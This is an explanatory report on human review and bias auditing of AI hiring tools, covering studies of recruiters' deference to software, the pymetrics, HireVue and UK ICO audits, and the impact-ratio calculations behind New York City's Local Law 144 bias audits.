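Ignoring the software can be a mistake too. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test's vendor graded applicants green, yellow or red, based on which answers it had found to predict success in the job. Managers saw the grades but could hire whomever they liked. With the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, a valuable gain in a job that the typical worker left after 99 days.

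The researchers then compared 445 managers by how often they went against the grades. For each person a manager hired, they counted one exception for every better-graded applicant who was not hired. They divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. For example, if ten green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs and the manager hires two greens and one yellow, the yellow hire went ahead of eight greens, which makes eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made the maximum of 3 × 10 = 30, so the exception rate is 8 ÷ 30, or 27%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

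Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time.

Hoffman and colleagues checked several innocent explanations for this. One is that the green applicants had turned the job down, which the researchers could not check directly because the data did not include offers. The result held when there were at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. Another is that managers had spotted weaknesses in particular green applicants. However, some of those applicants got jobs with the same firm a month or more later, and they stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. A third explanation is that the exceptions left sooner but worked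 harder. Figures on output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign of this.

This is fairly strong evidence that many managers overruled the test too often. It doesn't show that the firms should have removed the managers, because no firm hired strictly by the test. It also doesn't show that the managers discriminated by race or sex, since the researchers use "bias" to mean any preference that works against the employer's interests.

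### When does overruling help?

The findings on deference and on overruling are compatible because the advice differed in quality. Wilson and colleagues gave people advice that didn't help them identify the best of the qualified applicants, while the managers had a test that predicted how long people would stay. A reviewer should defer more to useful advice, but she often can't tell whether the advice she has is useful.

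Suppose software rejects 10,000 applicants, and a reviewer advances half of those it wrongly rejected and 2% of those it rightly rejected. If 1% of the rejections are wrongful, she correctly advances 50 people and mistakenly advances 198, so about four-fifths of her corrections are errors. If 20% are wrongful, she correctly advances 1,000 and mistakenly advances 160, although her skill is the same. Even in the first case, an employer might accept about four wasted interviews to find one good applicant, and that applicant would certainly want the employer to do so.

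It also matters whether the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. The managers were filling simple jobs and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they may have had little to add. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled work.

Human review worked better at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about vacancies. An AI first offers them 100 candidates for each job. They can look through these or skip them, and then run their own searches. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) They calculated the impact ratio for women, counting everyone whose CV was available:

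| Who chose the candidates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| The AI, taking its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters choosing from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |
| Both of these steps together | 0.85 |

So the recruiters reduced the AI's gap, even though Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and sex from the search results. But they chose when to use the AI and may have skipped it for certain kinds of job, so comparing 0.81 with 0.85 is not a fair test. The improvement from 0.70 to 0.79 is more convincing, because the recruiters were choosing from the AI's lists. A gap may also partly reflect who was qualified, because the calculation includes everyone in the database.

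Jobindex's recruiters could also look beyond the list, unlike participants in the American and European experiments. A recruiter who can only accept or reject the software's suggestions cannot find the candidates it left out.

Better software may make reviewers worse. Kaya and Bogers summarise a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI. With higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, apparently because they stopped paying attention, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

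### What recruiters read

Evidence on how long recruiters spend per application is poor. The often-repeated figure of six seconds comes from the job site TheLadders, which tracked the eye movements of 30 recruiters, according to the World Economic Forum's *What recruiters look for on your CV* (2014). Newer studies record what recruiters open, which is at least as useful.

At Jobindex, recruiters saw an average of 106 search results per job (median 84) and clicked on an average of 24 for details (median 16). Their instructions were to contact 15 to 25 people per job, which gave them a reason to keep looking that a recruiter with three interview slots would not have. They skipped the AI's recommendations entirely for 37% of jobs.

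Recruiters at micro1, the platform whose AI interviews applicants, relied on the software more. Aka and colleagues report that in the larger experiment there, recruiters concentrated on the 287 people who met the AI interview's pass mark, about 1% of those invited. The AI's report gives its conclusions and a link to the video and full transcript, but recruiters typically didn't use the link.

It isn't clear whether explanations would make reviewers check recommendations more. The European professionals saw a breakdown of every recommendation and still followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. But no group received recommendations without a breakdown, so the experiment can't show what effect the breakdown had. Wilson and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that explanations sometimes reduce overreliance, depending on the explanation and the task.

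*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, proposes comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to the evidence. Such a test would need to include some bad recommendations. If explanations help, reviewers should accept more of the good recommendations and fewer of the bad ones. If they accept more of both, the explanations have only made them trust the AI more.

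### Do oversight rules protect flawed software?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people generally can't provide the oversight that such policies require, so the policies make faulty software look acceptable and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm it does. He was writing about governments, but hiring has the same problem. Workday says its customers make the decisions, but a customer's recruiter may have read only the applications that Workday's software labelled "strong".

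Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. Private employers have no equivalent of public approval, but they could provide evidence that their oversight works.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it fails because employers organise it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, among other things, that reviewers know they may overrule the software, practise on cases where it is wrong, see a confidence level for each recommendation, and not be penalised for slowing down the queue. Wilson and colleagues' participants had hardly any of this help. The researchers still want to keep people in hiring decisions, because people are flexible and can take responsibility.

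This is a good argument against abolishing human review, and the results from Jobindex support it. But it doesn't justify a rule that only requires a person to be involved somewhere, since an employer could comply by having a recruiter approve everything.

Proving that review works is difficult, though. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a reviewer deferred too much without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. In EU discrimination law, what counts as unbiased depends more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) works through a hiring example in which the employer defines the risks and relevant outcomes, such as later job performance, when it sets up the oversight. That would help, but the employer can't measure the later job performance of applicants it rejected.

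### Four ways to review rejections

Suppose software has rejected 10,000 applications and a careful reading takes five minutes. An employer could organise the review in at least four ways:

| Design | Reading time | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every rejection | 833 hours, or almost none if she just clicks "approve" | Obvious mistakes | Bias between similar applicants |
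| A person reads the 1,000 applications closest to the cut-off | 83 hours | Near misses | Good applicants with very low scores |
| Rejected applicants can appeal, and 500 do | 42 hours | Factual mistakes that applicants know about | Anyone who doesn't appeal |
| A person rereads 1,000 random rejections without seeing the scores | 83 hours | Any kind of mistake, within the sample | Mistakes the reader would make too |

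Of these designs, only approving every rejection could in principle catch every mistake, but few employers will pay for 833 hours of reading. An earlier study found a median reading time of 31 seconds for software engineers' résumés. At that speed the work would take 86 hours, and the reviewer would have little time to disagree with the software. The experiments above didn't test this exact task, but they give little reason to expect her to catch subtle bias.

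Reading only borderline cases seems more sensible, because a small error in the score can change the result. A lending case study by the Berlin research institute HIIG gives this some support, as it found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But this approach relies on the software to identify the doubtful cases. Workday's system could label an application "low" because it was not in English, and a review of borderline cases would miss it. A second reading might not add much near the cut-off either. In the company records that Li and colleagues studied, applicants passed by strict résumé screeners did no better than those passed by lenient ones.

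Appeals make use of what applicants know. An applicant whose licence the software overlooked can quickly point out the mistake if the employer tells her she was rejected for lacking one, but she can only guess at the reason if she receives a standard rejection email. Confident and well-informed people would probably appeal more often, so appeals could help some groups more than others. Gaudeul and colleagues list review on appeal as one type of oversight but did not test it. Some laws give applicants a right to human review, but this does not show how many mistakes such reviews correct.

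Random blind rereading works like the auditor's sample of rejections described earlier, and it helps only the people who happen to be sampled. But the reader can't defer to a score she hasn't seen, and the sample includes people at the very bottom of the ranking. Aka and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They hired a senior developer from outside the platform to check 60 interview transcripts for three programming skills without seeing the AI's ratings. The developer agreed with the AI on 96% of the 180 ratings and was stricter in all seven disagreements. This suggests that the AI wasn't failing people who had shown a skill, but the check asked a narrow question and covered only people who had finished the interview.

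An employer with 83 hours should probably start with the random sample, because the result shows whether the other designs are worth running. It is also the only one of the four designs that gives good audit evidence about rejections as a whole. If a blind reader would have rejected 99% of the people the software rejected, its decisions were probably sound by the employer's own criteria. A manager's approval of 99% of the rejections is weaker evidence, because she may not be reading the applications.

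An employer that still wants someone to approve every rejection can check whether the reviewer is paying attention by hiding 20 clearly qualified applications among the rejected ones. If she approves the rejection of 18 of them, her approval of the others is weak evidence that those rejections were correct.

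## Inspections of vendors by invited auditors and by a regulator

An employer can check its own reviewers, but it usually can't see how the vendor built and tested the software. Two American vendors invited auditors to examine this in 2020, and the UK's data protection regulator inspected a group of vendors, with their agreement, in 2023 and 2024. They found careful testing in some places and poor practice in others, but none of them measured how often the software rejects people it should have advanced.

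### The pymetrics audit

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe the more thorough of the two invited audits. Its subject was pymetrics, the vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. (Christo Wilson, who led the audit, is a computer scientist at Northeastern University and not the Wilson behind the experiments on reviewers.)

To build a model, pymetrics typically had 50 to 100 of an employer's best performers in a role play twelve games. The software learned how their play differed from that of a sample of other players. Before releasing the model, pymetrics tested it on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. It calculated impact ratios twice, once counting the top half of scores as a pass and once counting the top 30%.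 The company promised not to release any model with a ratio below 0.8 at either cutoff.

The auditors set out to check that promise. In March 2020 the university and pymetrics signed a contract that settled the scope, which came down to five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying bad training data?
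4. Could a careless or malicious pymetrics employee release a biased model?
5. Do the company's choices in preparing the data make the test misleading?

That summer the auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received internal manuals, source code and eight of the files in which the company's data scientists build models. One file was a blank template, six came from recent projects for employers, and one came with the full data behind it. The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, but didn't tell the company which tests they planned to run.

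The code applied the rule correctly and did not use race or sex as inputs. For the third question, the auditors acted as a dishonest employer and fed in manipulated training data. Every path through the code led to the fairness test, which either detected the biased model or made the software find a fairer one.

The fourth answer was less reassuring because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading the model anyway. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection, but they judged it by its design and do not report planting a faulty model to see whether the reviewer noticed.

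The last question was about missing data. Some players skip games, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. The auditors found that the pattern of missing data differed between racial groups, so this method could have distorted the test. They repeated the test with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still complied until the pass mark rose beyond the 80th percentile. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had set out.

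### What the contract left out

The auditors accepted considerable limits, agreeing not to question the four-fifths rule itself or to test combined groups such as Black women. Pymetrics had been interested in combined groups, but worried that it could face a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations don't require.

The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. Pymetrics showed them confidential validation results, which they urged the company to publish. This is the most important omission for applicants, because software can pass a fairness test and still be bad at choosing people.

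Pymetrics paid for the audit, though with more safeguards than most such arrangements have. It paid the university through a research grant, in full, before the auditors delivered their findings. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* includes the contract, the budget and his agreement not to work for a competitor. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Their original report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, is public except for a redacted section on how the company trains models. Four pymetrics employees are among the later paper's eight authors, but according to the paper they neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results.

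These terms made it hard for pymetrics to buy a favourable answer, but it could still influence the questions. That matters because Bommasani and colleagues, in the study described earlier, found that about one in ten of the positions they could test failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants.

Both results can be right, because the audit checked a test that pymetrics ran on its reference group before releasing a model, and the people who apply for a particular job may be quite different from that group. Christo Wilson and colleagues had warned that they couldn't directly check how well the reference group represented job seekers. Pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants every year, which should have exposed such gaps, but the audit didn't cover those retests.

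The auditors also had to rely on some of Pymetrics' figures. The company told them that over 75% of players completed its survey on race and sex. In the data Bommasani and colleagues later obtained, only 40% of applicants had reported their race. The two figures may cover different people or questions, but an auditor would want to know which one described the applicants.

### The dispute over HireVue

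HireVue, which sells software for recorded video interviews, commissioned a narrower audit. It had faced criticism for analysing applicants' faces, including a privacy group's 2019 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career jobs. The firm worked mainly from documents and interviews, whereas the Northeastern team had run the code of the vendor it audited.

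In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examines early public audits and the incentives around them, Alex Engler objected that the audit report did not support so broad a claim. The report covered one use of the product and left out the facial analysis that critics had attacked. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have believed that the auditors had cleared the whole product. At about the time of the announcement, HireVue said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments.

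Both audits are out of date. Harver, another recruitment software company, bought pymetrics in 2022. HireVue still sells video interviews and assessments but no longer uses facial analysis. Neither audit is evidence about the language models that vendors have since added to their products.

### What the UK regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, can order an organisation to submit to an inspection, but it carried out these audits by consent. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, by barristers at Cloisters, calls the resulting insight "unprecedented" because vendors usually guard this information closely.

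The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) covers audits of vendors between August 2023 and May 2024. The vendors' tools searched databases for candidates, scored CVs and interview answers, or assessed people through games. The ICO left out generative AI. Inspectors read policies and design documents and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The ICO doesn't list running the software or comparing selection rates among its methods.

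The inspectors made 296 recommendations. Vendors accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The ICO later went back to some of the vendors with the most serious problems and found that they had started work on those problems. Vendors rated the audits at least 9 out of 10 on every feedback question, which suggests they found the advice useful, and perhaps also that the process was fairly comfortable for them.

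Its most important finding for bias audits is that several vendors guessed applicants' ethnicity and gender from their names or profiles, often without telling them, and then used the guesses to check for bias. The vendors could generally estimate only broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and most couldn't show that the guesses were accurate enough.

Wrong guesses about applicants' race can hide a gap in pass rates. Suppose software passes 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. The groups are the same size, and the vendor guesses race wrongly for one in five people in each group. The people it labels white then pass at a rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 21% = 28.2%, and those it labels Black pass at 22.8%. The vendor reports a ratio of 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. This example assumes that the errors are unrelated to applicants'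 scores. Under that assumption, a measured gap is still worth investigating, but finding no gap is only weak evidence that none exists.

The ICO recommends asking applicants directly, in an optional survey after the recruitment process. It says reusing the equality data employers collect from new hires would be more accurate than guessing but unlikely to comply with data protection law. That data would also leave out everyone the software rejected.

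One vendor let recruiters filter candidates in or out by inferred gender and ethnicity. An outside firm ran the vendor's only bias test, using artificial data.

Excessive data collection was mainly a problem with tools that search for candidates. Some vendors had copied information from millions of profiles on job sites and social media, and a few stored photographs. One said publicly that it kept profiles for a year, but it restarted that period whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. By contrast, a vendor that graded written applications looked at no more than ten years of work history and gave each employer a separate model, trained only on that employer's applicants.

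Most vendors had tested their software's accuracy before launch, usually by comparing its output with expected results. One had run no planned test and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO was fairly lenient because this tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could correct, but it said the same standard would usually be unlawful for software that made decisions on its own. A tool barely better than random can still do a lot of damage if recruiters read only the top of its list.

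Responsibility was often unclear as well. One vendor's privacy policy sent applicants to the employer's policy for details, and the employer's policy sent them back to the vendor's. Some vendors tried to make employers responsible for all legal compliance, even though the vendors had decided how to use applicants' data.

### The regulator turns to employers

After inspecting vendors, the ICO turned to their customers, the employers. It had already published questions for employers to ask before buying a tool (ICO, 2024). For *Recruitment rewired* (ICO, 2026), it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO states that the exercise was "not an audit or investigation".

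The ICO report's main finding is that many employers are probably letting software make decisions alone without realising it. They believe the tool only supports a recruiter, so they leave out the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions. The report's *Key findings* chapter notes that the conflict between saving time and properly involving a person was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates.

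The ICO does not count every automatic rejection as an automated decision. If a system rejects an applicant for answering "no" to a question about the right to work, the ICO's view is that the system has made no decision, because it applied a fixed rule without evaluating her. The extra safeguards for automated decisions therefore don't cover her, even if she misread the question.

Many of the employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, but a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. The ICO did not examine outcomes itself and named no employers or tools. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO published its findings on 31 March 2026 alongside draft guidance and signalled that enforcement may follow where employers fall short.

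### What auditors say they lack

Auditors working under New York City's bias audit law have the most experience of auditing recruitment software repeatedly. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). The interviewees reported trouble getting data and disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The law also left important terms vague, including those that determine which tools it covers, so companies and auditors had to decide what they meant. Auditors hired by a vendor have particular trouble getting data because employers often hold the records of applicants' race and sex.

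In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe similar problems from their work at Eticas, a firm that sells audits and auditing software. The law sets no requirements for where the data comes from or how old it is. They suspect that the data in some published audits came from outside New York, because of the mix of groups in it.

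The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite census figures in which the groups below 2%, counted separately by sex, add up to about 346,000 New Yorkers. They want the city to abolish the exclusion. That would at least make the numbers for these groups public, although many would be too small to support a firm conclusion.

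Lam and colleagues also point out that a vendor's data may show who received a high score but not who got a job, so an auditor has to decide what counts as success. They give the example of software that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact people on the first. An auditor who counts everyone on the list as selected might find no gap between groups, even if one group appears mainly on page three.

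The auditors' own incentives may be a bigger problem. Lam and colleagues, who work for an auditing firm, warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its product. Very little stops an auditor from making its audits easy to pass to win customers, and a firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, since companies pay their own auditors, but it has long-established rules and regulators to enforce them.

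### Taking the vendor's word for it

Buyers who can't inspect a product often have to rely on what the vendor writes about it. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 forms that vendors completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The form asks 23 open questions about an AI system, including how well it performs. The products, which included chatbots for residents and tools for reviewing building permits, were for public agencies, so the results may not apply to private employers buying screening software.

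Vendors described the intended use fairly well but gave much less information that a buyer could check. They gave no performance results in 21 of the 39 forms, and in 18 of those 21 they mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. In 22 forms they said little or nothing useful about training data. One vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report, which may interest a buyer but doesn't measure the quality of the reports.

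Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition makes completed forms searchable. Others feared that competitors would read their answers. Vendors that had built their product on another company's language model often didn't know what data had gone into the model. The researchers suggest using the forms to start a conversation with the vendor, not as proof of quality. For instance, an employer could ask a vendor that claims "high accuracy" for the actual figure and the data it came from.

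### Invited auditor or regulator?

The pymetrics audit and the ICO's inspections have almost opposite strengths:

| | Pymetrics audit, 2020 | ICO audits, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | The auditors and the vendor, by contract | The regulator |
| Who paid | The vendor, through the university | The regulator |
| Power to compel | None | Available, but these audits relied on consent |
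| Depth | Ran code and tested a model on real data | Read documents and interviewed staff |
| Publication | Named the vendor and explained each test | Combined findings, with no vendors named |

The ICO was more independent than the Northeastern team and looked at several vendors, so it found faults that a company would be unlikely to pay someone to publish. But an applicant can't tell from its findings whether the software that scored her was carefully tested or only "at least better than random". Anyone can read what the Northeastern team found at pymetrics, but that covers only one vendor, which was confident enough to invite them. Vendors with more to hide had more reason to decline the ICO's audits, so those that agreed may also have been better than average.

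Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose combining the two. Companies would keep hiring their own auditors, and the regulator would pick a small share of the audited systems at random for a full inspection. It would run the software to check that the data matched the system in use. If the regulator picked 5% each year, a vendor would have about a 23% chance of at least one inspection in five years. Whether that would deter a dishonest vendor depends on the penalty. The inspections would also give the regulator an estimate of how often ordinary audits miss something.

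## New York City's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 makes auditing compulsory, whereas Pymetrics invited its auditors and the ICO inspected only vendors that agreed. Employers that use certain hiring software must have it independently audited for bias every year and must publish the results. No government had previously required this for commercial software. The law has produced public figures on tools from more than 20 vendors, but those figures can hide large gaps between groups, and most employers have published nothing.

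### Which tools count

The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the enforcing agency, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists three conditions for the law to cover a tool. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must help employers make employment decisions, which include screening applicants as well as hiring them. It must also substantially assist or replace a person's judgement. In addition, the job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to an office there.

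The first condition excludes the simplest software because it requires a technique that identifies which inputs matter, and how much, to make its predictions more accurate. A filter that rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about the right to work doesn't do this, so it presumably isn't covered. The law also doesn't cover software, such as Jobindex's, that searches for people who haven't applied.

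The third condition causes the most trouble. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this condition if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. If a recruiter reads only the 40 top-scoring applications out of 500, the score looks like the main criterion, but the employer could argue that she chose whom to interview by reading résumés and used the score only to sort them.

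Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the software requires an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit, because they give its output different weight. Regulators often let companies judge whether a rule applies to them, but under New York City's law an employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone that it uses the software, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

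### What employers must do

An employer with a covered tool needs an audit before using it and a new one every year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor can arrange an audit for its customers to share, but each employer is still responsible for having one.

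The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool. It must also list the number of applicants, the pass rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Including combined groups, such as Black women, is a strength compared with the pymetrics audit, which left them out by agreement.

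The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, so an audit under it could easily have missed the age limits alleged in the iTutor case. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes these omissions, and the law's definition of a covered tool, partly to industry lobbying.

At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and what qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The city's guide requires instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, not the right to opt out that DLA Piper describes. As Wright and colleagues read the law, an employer needn't offer a human alternative unless another law requires one, for instance because of a disability. Other applicants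 may have to accept the software or not apply.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the maximum for an employer with ten postings could be the same or ten times as high.

Local Law 144 does not prohibit any audit result, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other laws still apply. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that employers may be liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless they can show that the tool is job-related and justified by business necessity, and that no other, less discriminatory practice would do. A bad audit result could therefore help someone sue, which gives employers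 a reason not to publish one.

### Two ways to calculate a pass rate

Some tools select applicants or sort them into categories, and others only give them a score. The law has a formula for each:

- *Tools that select:* selection rate = applicants selected ÷ all applicants in the group
- *Tools that score:* scoring rate = applicants scoring above the median ÷ all applicants in the group

The median is the score that splits the whole sample in half. In both cases, the auditor then compares the groups' rates with the usual impact ratio.

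The formula for scores can badly mislead, because few employers interview half of the people who apply. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the men's scores are more spread out, with more men at the very top and the very bottom:

| Who passes | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Top 20% | 240 | 160 | 0.67 |
| Top 5% | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |

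The published audit would report the first row, so it would show no gap even for an employer that interviews only the top 5% and passes 8% of men and 2% of women.

Using the median as the cutoff can also exaggerate a disparity. If 60% of men and 40% of women score above the median, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.67. But an employer that rejects only the lowest-scoring 5% might pass 97% of men and 93% of women, a ratio of 0.96.

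One argument for using the median is that it makes audits comparable when many employers use the same tool with different cut-offs. But auditors could report results at several cut-offs without much more work, and some already do. For the retailer Burlington, DCI Consulting Group compared the groups both with only the top tier counted as a pass and with the top two tiers counted. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring the gap at every point in the distribution of scores.

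### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for the audits, because the city keeps no central collection. (Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU, which campaigns against biased hiring software.) By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. The reports came from 31 organisations and 11 auditing firms. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit report, although an industry report found that more than 98% use an applicant tracking system. Not every such system includes a tool the law covers, so the gap between those figures suggests non-compliance but doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

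Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. The law lets several employers pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

Pooling data from many employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a pooled audit covers 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and the tool passes 40% of both sexes at every employer except one. That employer contributed 500 men and 500 women, and with its settings the tool passed 40% of the men but only 20% of the women. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.5 at that employer, but the pooled rate for women is 39.8%, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.995. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. Different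 employers also posted results that seemed to come from the same analysis, as JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington did for HireVue's tools.

Another 16% of reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, but the city sets no standards for such data. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so it could not show how the tool treats people. A second audit used test data in which every group passed at exactly the same rate.

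Of the 116 audits, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of that for white applicants, while the rest showed no clear pattern.

A single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their fourteen combinations. With up to 23 comparisons, some for very small groups, one ratio could fall below 0.8 by chance. The number of comparisons per audit also explains why an earlier count looks much better. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports exceeded 0.8, which leaves about 15 low ratios, or slightly more than one per report.

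Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the ratio. The formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that was. Some auditors had compared groups with one that didn't have the highest rate. One left out groups below 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group but still reported their ratios. Ratios for two HackerRank tools, including one that detects plagiarism, have to be read differently. Being "selected" by a plagiarism detector is bad for a candidate, so a group with a low ratio is better off. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios, but a job seeker reading the table could easily misunderstand it.

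The audits also often lacked basic facts. In 86% of them, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, though the law requires it. In 62%, they couldn't find the type of job. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, but the public record doesn't show which.

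Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Another published a dashboard, based entirely on test data, that showed every result in green. One auditor passed tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result.

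### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

Many applicants don't answer questions about their race or sex, and the law forbids auditors from guessing the answers, so the audits leave them out of the calculation. At least some applicants were missing for this reason from 83% of the audits, and in several audits the applicants of unknown race or sex far outnumbered the rest. The ban is still sensible, because the ICO found vendors guessing without evidence that their guesses were accurate enough.

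Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women pass, so the impact ratio for women is 0.90. Another 600 applicants didn't state their sex, and 150 of them passed. The audit ignores all 600. In the worst case for women, every one of the 150 who passed is a man and every one of the 450 who failed is a woman. The rates are then

- men: (300 + 150) ÷ (1,000 + 150) = 39.1%
- women: 270 ÷ (1,000 + 450) = 18.6%

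and the ratio is 0.48. In the opposite case, women do much better than men.

Neither extreme is likely. If the 600 are half men and half women, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if women make up fewer than 50 of the 150 who passed. Women who didn't state their sex would then have done much worse relative to men than women who did. That is possible, but an auditor would want a reason to believe it.

A reader of a real audit has less to go on, because the law requires employers to publish how many applicants are unknown but not how many of them passed. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated a simpler range for each group:

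a ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) ÷ (n + x)

where n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, a is the number of those who passed, and x is the number of unknown applicants. The lower end assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and failed, and the upper end that they all belong to it and passed. They then divided both ends by the highest group's published rate. In the example, women's selection rate could be anywhere from 16.9% to 54.4%, and their impact ratio from 0.56 to 1.81. (The true worst case is lower still, since this method leaves the men's rate unchanged.)

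With this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. They consider this milder assumption unlikely to hold, but it is more realistic than putting every unknown applicant in a single group. The 70% figure is the share of ratios for which the audits can't rule out a value below 0.8, not an estimate of how many tools have a gap that large.

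Employers could narrow the range with little effort by publishing the pass rate for unknown applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If nearly all of these applicants passed, for example, they can't include many rejected women.

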